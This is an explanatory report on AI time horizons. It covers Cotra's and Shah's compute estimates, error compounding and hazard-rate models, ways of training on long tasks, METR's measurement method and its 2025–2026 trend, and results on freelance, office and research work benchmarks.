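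A finished model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take to do it, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The research organisation METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

The time it takes to do a task can be very different from the time it takes to find out whether it was done well. A large program may take a programmer a month to write, but if tests cover each function, developers can see within minutes whether a change to the model helped. Interviewing a job applicant takes an hour, but the employer may need a year to find out whether the hire was a good one.

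### Cotra's estimate of the training cost

Cotra wanted to forecast when developers could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated the computation needed as

$$\text{training computation} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}.$$

$F$ is the number of calculations the model does per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much material as a person does in one second. $H$ is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds. $P$ is the number of weights, and $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of examples a model of that size needs. The computation required is therefore proportional to $H$.

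One of her examples was a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. She assumed that telling a better learner from a worse one takes an hour of play, or 3,600 seconds. For a model with 3 billion weights and $10^{11}$ calculations per second, with $K = 1{,}700$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, training takes about $2 \times 10^{25}$ calculations, which she estimated would cost $200 million. If one second of play were enough, the same formula would put the cost at about $60,000.

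For a transformative model, Cotra assumed about $10^{16}$ calculations per subjective second, somewhat more than her estimate for the human brain, and about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters. She considered three ranges for the effective horizon length. The last column shows the weight she gave each case, according to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI.

| Case | Effective horizon length | Median computation | Weight |
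|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | $10^{31}$ | 15% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | $10^{38}$ | 20% |

The remaining 35% went to other methods of estimation and to the possibility that all the estimates were too low. Training GPT-3 had taken about $10^{23}$ calculations, so even the short case needed about a hundred million times as many. The long case needed ten million times as many as the short case.

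Cotra took the long case seriously because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Training methods in 2020 were far less efficient. DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, whereas professional players train for a few years. She doubted that researchers could design a much more efficient learning method by hand, so she thought they would have to train a model to become a good learner, which is called meta-learning. Evolution produced good learners by selecting animals over generations that lasted months or years, so she used that range as a rough starting point for $H$, which she called her biggest source of uncertainty.

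Much of that uncertainty is about transfer, because training can mix quick and slow tasks. In one of Cotra's models, the horizons run from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times longer than the one before. Suppose 80% of the examples have a one-second horizon, 80% of the rest have a ten-second horizon, and so on. The average horizon is then about 15 minutes. If each share is 20%, the average is 4.4 years, about 150,000 times longer. A high share of quick tasks is enough only if skills learned on them carry over well to slower ones.

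### Shah's estimate of what pretraining saves

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used Hernandez and colleagues' formula for transfer from English to Python to estimate how much pretraining on a short task could reduce the compute needed to learn a long one. He assumed that the long task's horizon was $10^7$ times longer than the pretraining task's. A model with $3 \times 10^{14}$ weights would need $10^{13}$ examples to learn the long task from scratch. If learning a short task of similar difficulty takes $M$ units of compute, learning the long one takes $10^7 M$.

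Shah's idea was to make the model larger by a factor of $c$ and pretrain it on the short task. A larger model gets more out of pretraining, so it needs fewer long examples. But its pretraining takes $c^{0.8}$ times as much data and $c$ times as much computation per example, for a total cost of $c^{1.8} M$. To find how many long examples it still needs, he set the effective data transferred to $10^{13}$:

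$$19{,}000\,(D_F)^{0.18}\,(3 \times 10^{14}\, c)^{0.38} = 10^{13}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D_F \approx 7.74 \times 10^{17}\, c^{-2.1}.$$

Each long example costs $10^7$ times as much as a short one. Adding the two costs gives

$$\frac{\text{total cost}}{M} = c^{1.8} + 7.74 \times 10^{11}\, c^{-2.1}.$$

If $c$ is small, the long examples make up most of the total training requirement, and if $c$ is very large, pretraining does. The total is smallest near $c = 1{,}163$, where pretraining accounts for about 330,000 $M$ and the long examples for about 280,000 $M$. Together they come to about 610,000 $M$ instead of 10 million $M$, a sixteenfold reduction. Shah had already expected pretraining to save a couple of orders of magnitude, so the result hardly changed his forecast.

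He used only the coefficients for pretraining on English. With the coefficients for pretraining on the mix of English and code, the second term becomes $4.7 \times 10^{16}\, c^{-3.96}$, the best $c$ is about 900, and the saving rises to about 33-fold.

Both savings are too large, because the second term leaves out a cost. A model that is $c$ times larger also needs about $c$ times as much computation for each long example. Including this changes the exponent in Shah's formula from −2.1 to −1.1, and enlarging the model then no longer saves anything. With the coefficients for English and code, a saving of about 2.5-fold remains. (Neither this correction nor the 33-fold figure is Shah's.)

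Shah himself put little trust in the calculation. He saw no reason why the constants for English and Python should hold for a transformative task, and different values could completely change the answer. He also doubted that the formula would hold for such large models. At $c = 1{,}163$, the model would have about $3.5 \times 10^{17}$ weights, roughly 200 million times as many as the largest model that Hernandez and colleagues trained. The formula describes transfer between two kinds of next-token prediction, which both give feedback on every token, so it provides no evidence about tasks where the score arrives late.

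### Whether horizon length affects training in practice

Some critics of Cotra's forecast objected that if horizon length mattered this much, it would already appear in scaling laws, but the laws for language models have no term for it. They accepted that rare rewards slow down reinforcement learning (RL), but argued that brains and modern networks mostly avoid the problem by learning from denser signals, such as predicting what comes next. Defenders replied that horizon length is a property of the task, not the training method, and that researchers had measured scaling laws on tasks with quick feedback, where its effect would be hard to see.

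Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested the idea directly. They trained networks with RL to identify handwritten digits, with a reward for each correct answer. The reward depended only on the latest answer, but they made the training method also give credit to earlier ones, over a horizon of $h$ steps. The earlier answers had nothing to do with the reward, so a longer horizon added only noise. They varied $h$ from 1 to 256 and counted how many answers a network needed to reach 99% accuracy. Both their theory and their results gave approximately

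$$\text{answers needed} = a + b\,h.$$

Here $a$ is the experience the task would need even with immediate feedback, and $b\,h$ is the extra experience needed to average out the noise. Suppose $a$ is a million and $b$ is 10,000. Raising $h$ from 1 to 10 increases the total by only 9%, whereas raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 increases it about ninefold.

Hilton and colleagues wrote that this both supports and refines Cotra's analysis, since the cost does become proportional to the horizon once the horizon is long enough. They did not know whether any realistic task reaches that point. If $a$ is very large, as it may be for a skill such as writing good English, a moderately long horizon may add little to the cost. In their experiment, an answer had no effect on the next digit, but an agent in a real task has to reach situations where it can earn any reward, which could make long tasks harder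 than the formula suggests.

It is also unclear whether the results would extend smoothly to other tasks. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tests how well scaling laws for RL predict larger training runs, and argues that such laws do not exist for arbitrary environments. Average scores extrapolated poorly, but a rating similar to those used in chess extrapolated well. Forecasters therefore cannot assume that a long task follows a smooth law just because language modelling does.

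### What became of the forecast

In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the potential of short-horizon training as one of the reasons. By 2026, many forecasters expected transformative AI before 2040.

Horizon length does not seem to have been the main error. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes most of the error to underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected training methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was closer to 200%. Together with smaller errors, this made effective computation grow about 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. At that rate, a ten-million-fold gap closes in about seven years instead of thirteen, so even a large mistake about $H$ changes the forecast date less than one might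 expect.

Astral Codex Ten also argues that progress has ruled out the short case, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not transformative. But this confuses the two horizons. Cotra's short case was about how quickly training gives useful feedback, not how long tasks take people, and it still required $10^{31}$ calculations. Barnett and colleagues estimate that leading developers were using about $6 \times 10^{26}$ for pretraining in 2025. Better algorithms achieve more with each calculation than they did in 2020, but models' failure to be transformative at that scale is weak evidence against the short case.

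The growth in time horizons is, if anything, evidence for transfer. Developers have trained models mostly on next-token prediction, with RL on tasks much shorter than a month's work, and those models have become able to do steadily longer tasks. One would expect this if skills learned with quick feedback carry over. But this growth does not yet show that they carry over to work whose results take years to appear.

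### How small errors add up

A model that knows how to do every part of a long task can still fail it. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. It would complete a 100-step task 37% of the time if it were 99% reliable at each step, and 90% of the time if it were 99.9% reliable.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), the same reasoning gives the number of steps a model can complete at a chosen success rate $s$:

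$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

This $H_s$ is a number of steps, not Cotra's effective horizon. A model that is 99% reliable on each step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% reliability, the same chance extends to about 693 steps. The better model can therefore do tasks ten times as long, but it would score less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps. Benchmarks made of short tasks can thus make progress look slower than it is.

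Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they cannot plan them or because they make mistakes carrying out the plan, so they gave models a task that needed no planning. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. If "river" was 12 and "chair" was −5, the total after those two words was 7.

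All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first word. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fail that often, but its accuracy fell as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. When they made every earlier answer correct, models with more than 200 billion weights were still nearly perfect at turn 100. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors rose. Using a larger model did not solve this problem. They called the effect *self-conditioning*. A model trained to continue text may continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

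Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer in the prompt was wrong. RL may have trained them to produce the right answer rather than a likely continuation. They also worked out each turn without referring to their previous answers. Removing the earlier turns from the prompt also helped models that did not reason first, but telling them to check their work did not fully solve the problem.

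Reasoning also increased how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up no more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. These models are from 2025, and adding numbers is much easier than most work. The researchers considered success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, because an agent in a real task must also choose among many possible actions.

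### Whether the failure rate stays constant

Real tasks do not come divided into equal steps, but a similar formula can use time instead. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a person. If it completes half of all tasks of length $T_{50}$, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

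$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and $T_{50}$ is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. High reliability is possible only on much shorter tasks. An agent with a half-life of one hour reaches 80% reliability on tasks of about 19 minutes, 90% on tasks of 9 minutes and 99% on tasks of 52 seconds.

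The constant-failure-rate model fitted METR's data on software and research tasks about as well as METR's own curve did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes at 50% reliability, from which the model predicts a horizon of 19 minutes at 80% reliability. The measured figure was 15 minutes. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People's success rate seemed to fall more slowly than the model predicts as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then predict about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%. Ord noted that this could be because the data combined people of different ability.

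In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible formula to METR's data, which one can write as

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}.$$

The failure rate is constant when $k$ is 1 and falls as the task goes on when $k$ is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and a value of 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply for an agent or person who completes half of all one-hour tasks.

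| Length of task | Constant rate ($k = 1$) | AI agents ($k = 0.6$) | People ($k = 0.37$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

People therefore do better than models with the same 50% horizon on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Newer models failed less often overall than older ones, but their $k$ was almost the same. If $k$ measures something like the ability to recover from mistakes, that ability had not improved much as models got better.

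However, the failure rate could fall without agents recovering from mistakes, because some tasks are easier per minute than others. Agents fail most of the hard ones early, so the attempts still going after several hours are mostly on easier tasks. This would lower the average failure rate even if the rate within each task stayed the same. METR's curve also fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and the two give estimates that differ about twentyfold for the longest task an agent can complete 99% of the time. Much useful work requires that level of reliability, but Ord considers time horizons at that level deeply uncertain.

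Recovering from mistakes can make an agent much more reliable. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those mistakes, only 0.1% of its steps cause lasting damage. It then completes 100 steps about 90% of the time, compared with 37% if it repaired none. A coding agent can often recover, because a failed test reveals the mistake and an earlier version of the code is easy to restore. An agent that sends a client the wrong contract may not discover the mistake in time to fix it.

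### Getting a training signal from long attempts

Next-token prediction corrects a model at every token, so a million tokens of text give it a million corrections. If an agent writes a million tokens during a task and then receives a reward of 1 or 0, that reward contains at most one bit of information. GRPO can separate good steps from bad ones only by comparing many attempts, and long attempts take a lot of compute to repeat.

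The number of practice attempts shrinks quickly as tasks get longer. The 10,000 years of practice that Barnett and colleagues estimate would cover about a billion five-minute problems, but only about 525,000 projects that each take a month of working time. With one score per task, the short problems would give 2,000 times as many scores for the same amount of simulated work.

Long attempts can also leave expensive hardware idle. In a talk written up in AI Engineer's *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026), Ross Taylor and Chengxi Taylor of the RL company General Reasoning explained that processors may have to wait for an attempt to finish before they can train on it. Developers can keep them busy by training on finished attempts while others continue. But the model then changes while the longer attempts are still running, so those attempts come from an outdated version. In the company's experience,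 a delay of up to eight updates had usually been acceptable, but the delay could be far longer if an attempt took weeks.

One remedy is to score the work before it is finished. Developers can use a critic, a second network like the one in PPO, to estimate the chance of success at each point. If the estimate rises from 40% to 60% after the agent finds a bug, training can reinforce that step immediately. But if the estimate is wrong, training can reinforce the wrong steps. The critic also has to learn from attempts with known outcomes, and a new, slow task may have very few.

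People can provide early scores too. Cotra compared this to raising children, who do their homework for immediate approval although the benefits come years later. Judging a task may also be easier to learn than doing it, in which case a modest number of human ratings could train a model to score millions of attempts. Early scores help only if people know which early behaviour leads to good results, and a plausible guess can be wrong, as it was when Yao and colleagues rewarded agents for checking their work.

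Another remedy is to split the task. Cotra pointed out that people make long-term decisions through short steps of reasoning. An owner deciding whether to sell a company might estimate its value, then ask how many new customers it would need to be worth more and whether it could attract them. A model could learn each kind of step with quick feedback and combine many of them to reach a decision. Developers could then train it to reach the same decision directly. AlphaZero learned similarly, by searching through many moves and training its network to imitate the result of the search.

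AI agents already seem to complete some of their longest tasks by splitting them into parts. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's tasks. A commenter on the report's LessWrong copy attributes the success on very long tasks mainly to how easily agents can divide and delegate them, and less to RL on such tasks. The commenter expected weaker results on work that would be hard to give to a large team whose members each knew little about the whole. Ngo had made a similar objection to Drexler's AI services.

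Developers can also change how long an attempt lasts. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) proposes matching the number of turns to the agent's current ability instead of always allowing the maximum. An agent that still loses track of the task after ten turns learns little from a hundred.

Very long attempts also exceed the amount of text a model can read at once. Models commonly handle this by summarising their work as the space fills up and then continuing from the summary. General Reasoning proposes using RL to train the summaries along with the work itself, so that the model learns what it will need later. If a summary leaves out an important detail, the model may be unable to recover it unless it also keeps files or can search its earlier work. A good summary might also help by leaving out the model's past mistakes, since Sinha and colleagues found that models did better without them in view.

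With all of these methods, developers still have to wait for real consequences. Cotra noted that waiting does not have to take much computation, because an agent might act for an hour and then do nothing until the result arrives. But if each result takes five years, developers cannot go through many rounds of training. They can sometimes use historical records instead. General Reasoning's KellyBench, for example, has agents bet on a past season of Premier League football. This works because small bets do not affect who wins the matches. A company's records are harder to use this way because they do not show what would have happened if its executives had made different decisions.

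## Results on long tasks and paid work

METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence that skills learned on quick tasks carry over to longer ones, though some of the training tasks may have closely resembled METR's. It also matters whether models do as well on paid work.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. When METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

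An agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR's staff check suspicious attempts for cheating. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it then fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T_{50})^{b}}.$$

$S(t)$ is the predicted chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$. $T_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon, and $b$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% imply a $b$ of about 1. The curve predicts that the model completes about a third of two-hour tasks and 9% of ten-hour tasks.

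The time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can work on its own. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that needs the same two-hour job done every week might therefore find that an agent succeeds every time or never does.

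METR also tries to avoid counting a set of short, independent tasks as one long task. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems counts as 1,000 one-hour tasks, because 1,000 people could share the work. A more typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem.

### The trend from 2025 to late 2026

METR's 2025 paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is slightly more than tripling each year. After METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the recent rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

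| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The last figure comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update's doubling time is still about 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, horizons grew about fortyfold in a year and a half. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, they would have reached only about six hours.

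The speed of progress surprised forecasters who knew the data well. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Less than two months later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

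### How much the horizons can tell us

Estimates for the newest models are imprecise because METR has few long tasks. METR (2026) reported that it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 of them, up from 14, take people eight hours or more. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The longer tasks in the November update should help, but people's times on very long tasks are more often estimated than measured.

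With so few tasks, small details can change the result. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, although its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. The horizon was this low because the model failed all six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of which came from hacking contests. A developer could have raised the model's horizon considerably by training it on similar contests. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a statistical mistake in its analysis lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

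METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong writer repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Also counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because ignoring people who gave up on a task makes it look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also distort the trend.

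Even if the length of tasks that models can do, measured in human time, doubles at a steady rate, the models may not be progressing steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI vary instead of assuming a straight line. Across 26 models, tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Recent growth is more impressive than it looks because it took place in the range where difficulty rises more steeply.

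The people METR times also know less about each task than an experienced employee would, and METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. In the 2025 paper, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. A task that METR counts as 40 hours might therefore take an experienced insider two to eight hours. For an experienced team's backlog, the horizon is likely to be much shorter than the headline figure.

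Horizons also vary greatly between domains. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. If that ratio still held, a model with a 40-hour horizon for software would have one of 24 to 60 minutes for visual computer use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. The measure can fail even within software. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether a model could do it, although more expensive jobs presumably took people longer.

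### Tasks that need judgement

Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and success criteria that can be checked automatically. In earlier work, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole work instead of running automatic tests. For example, code might pass every test but be too disorganised to maintain.

The November update therefore included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers do similar work themselves, so they were well placed to judge whether a design was useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful. It also reports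 that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile unless a design can just clear METR's bar without being good enough to use. The models have clearly improved, but the two labels are too coarse to give a growth rate.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The result doesn't show whether the models reasoned badly or simply disagreed with the human experts, since philosophy has no answer key. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

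### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has better access to everyday work than any outside evaluator because its own researchers give agents tasks all day. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had achieved its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

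OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finish research tasks without human help. The table gives the figures as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates doubled or nearly tripled in seven months, but the October agents still needed help with about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person most of a day. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The table understates the progress if researchers gave agents harder tasks as the agents improved, and overstates it if they learned to avoid tasks on which agents fail.

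The kind of task mattered as well as its length. OpenAI estimated that, between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Ease of checking does not obviously explain the difference, because engineers can test whether such code is fast and correct, while deciding which oddity in a training run deserves attention takes some judgement.

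METR's formula, fitted to the middle of each band, allows a rough comparison with METR's benchmark. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16 minutes. The 80% estimates are very uncertain because the data contain no tasks shorter than two hours, but they show how agents can become much more likely to finish long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Some failures, such as those caused by a vague request, may have little to do with task length.

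The writer Ramez Naam thinks data like these discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam used scores on other benchmarks to extend the chart and estimated that the best models in September should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times Naam's estimate for real tasks inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate for Google (about 9 minutes). The gaps fell to 33-fold and 41-fold when Naam compared the same models on both measures.

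Differences in how people measure time could explain much of the gap at 50%. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is based on times from people new to the task. If OpenAI's estimates of human effort assume a researcher who knows the project, a week for METR's contractors could correspond to two to eight hours at OpenAI, and the lower figure is close to what OpenAI observed. This adjustment can't close the 133-fold gap at 80%, though part of that gap comes from Naam's extrapolation. Some of the assigned tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam lists among the responses to the essay. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to make an idea work when the idea is wrong.

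Agents can be useful even if they often need help. Asked hypothetically in a survey, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computation a day in October, and those of a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth.

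### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. The projects include product animations, architectural plans, video games, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the mean was about 29 hours and $630.

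An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce everything the client asked for. Human judges, rather than a program, then compare its work with the freelancer's. The work counts as a success if it satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. This standard is demanding because an agent gets no credit for an otherwise excellent animation that is missing one scene.

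The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Few benchmarks of realistic work have seen scores rise this much in 13 months. Progress might look smoother with partial credit, since a model that gradually improves at every part of a project can suddenly begin to pass.

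In 2025, judges found poor quality in about 46% of the failed work they analysed and incomplete work in about 36%. Roughly 18% had technical faults, such as corrupt files, and 15% had inconsistencies, such as a house that changed appearance between views. Some work had more than one fault. Agents delivered videos that stopped after a few seconds and drawings that looked like a child's. Projects that require an agent to inspect its own visual work, such as animation and three-dimensional design, were the hardest for these early agents. Their few successes were mostly in audio editing, simple images, written reports and interactive charts. Fable 5.2 must have succeeded at many other kinds of project to reach 41.3%, but it still failed most projects.

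GPT-6 Astra's result shows that a model's time horizon on software tasks is a poor guide to its success on other paid work. If its success rate fell with task length as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did, a 40-hour horizon would imply success on nearly 80% of projects of median length. It actually scored about 21% across all the projects. Visual work probably explains part of the difference, and the higher standard probably explains part of the rest.

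The index also leaves out much freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client or working in a team, so an agent never has to find out what a client wants when the client is unsure.

### Office work

Models score much higher on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) asked people with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. The tasks include writing a legal brief, making an engineering drawing and preparing a nursing care plan, and they took professionals about seven hours on average. Other experts compared the model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they preferred the model's work or called it a tie.

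The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 reached 83.0% in March 2026. By that measure, models already produce many professional documents about as well as experts do, but an expert can prefer most of a model's well-presented reports and still find one unusable because of a serious mistake. The judgements are also noisy, since two human graders agreed only 71% of the time.

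GDPval gives the model most of the context it needs. Somebody has already decided what document to write, found the relevant files and explained the request. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed much of this context, GPT-5 did worse. GDPval's tasks are closer to well-prepared assignments than to ordinary office work, where people often have to find out what needs doing.

Agents do worse when they have to do more of the job themselves. Harvey, a legal AI company, built its Legal Agent Benchmark to resemble lawyers' work. *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 could not complete any of the benchmark's tasks in March 2026, the same month it scored 83% on GDPval. By November, GPT-6.2 completed about 16% of them. This is fast progress. General models had looked strong on Harvey's earlier benchmark a year before.

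Both law results could plausibly describe the same model. A model might write a good memo on a termination clause from documents that a lawyer has selected, but fail when it has to search the client's files, notice a later amendment and update the memo. The first task is more useful to a law firm that wants its lawyers to work faster, and the second to one that wants to reduce staff.

### Being right once and being right every time

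A model can score well on single attempts and still be unreliable. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers tested this with questions that are easy for people. The researchers built the 544 questions from ones that at least one model had answered wrongly. The best five of 18 models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. When a question counted only if the model was right across repeated tries and close variants, those five averaged 86%.

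The fall of about 11 percentage points means that on roughly one question in nine, the models gave the right answer on some tries but not all. If each model had failed the same 3% of questions every time, repeating the questions would not have changed the score. For comparison, a model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would be right five times in a row about 86% of the time.

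Unpredictable errors are difficult for a business to manage. The accounts department can give a person the one type of invoice that a model always misreads, but if the model occasionally misreads invoices of any type, somebody has to check them all or accept the errors. Such errors also compound over a long task unless the agent notices and corrects them.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on the exam, and giving models more time to reason reduced these errors far less than it reduced errors with text. The same weakness appears in the short time horizons METR measured for visual computer use and in the early failures on the Remote Labor Index. Better perception could therefore improve results on many kinds of paid work, even without better planning or judgement. But the exam's questions are short and have clear answers, so it doesn't measure consistency on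 open-ended work, where even the experts who grade GDPval often disagree.

### The dispute over hard-to-check work

Researchers disagree about what these uneven results mean for the future. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what models can do.

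Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, disagrees with the common argument that AI is improving only at tasks where a computer can check the answer. He thinks people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. He says models are only "a couple of years behind" on hard-to-check tasks, and may be improving more slowly than average, but still fast, at a few kinds of work, such as creative writing and choosing research problems.

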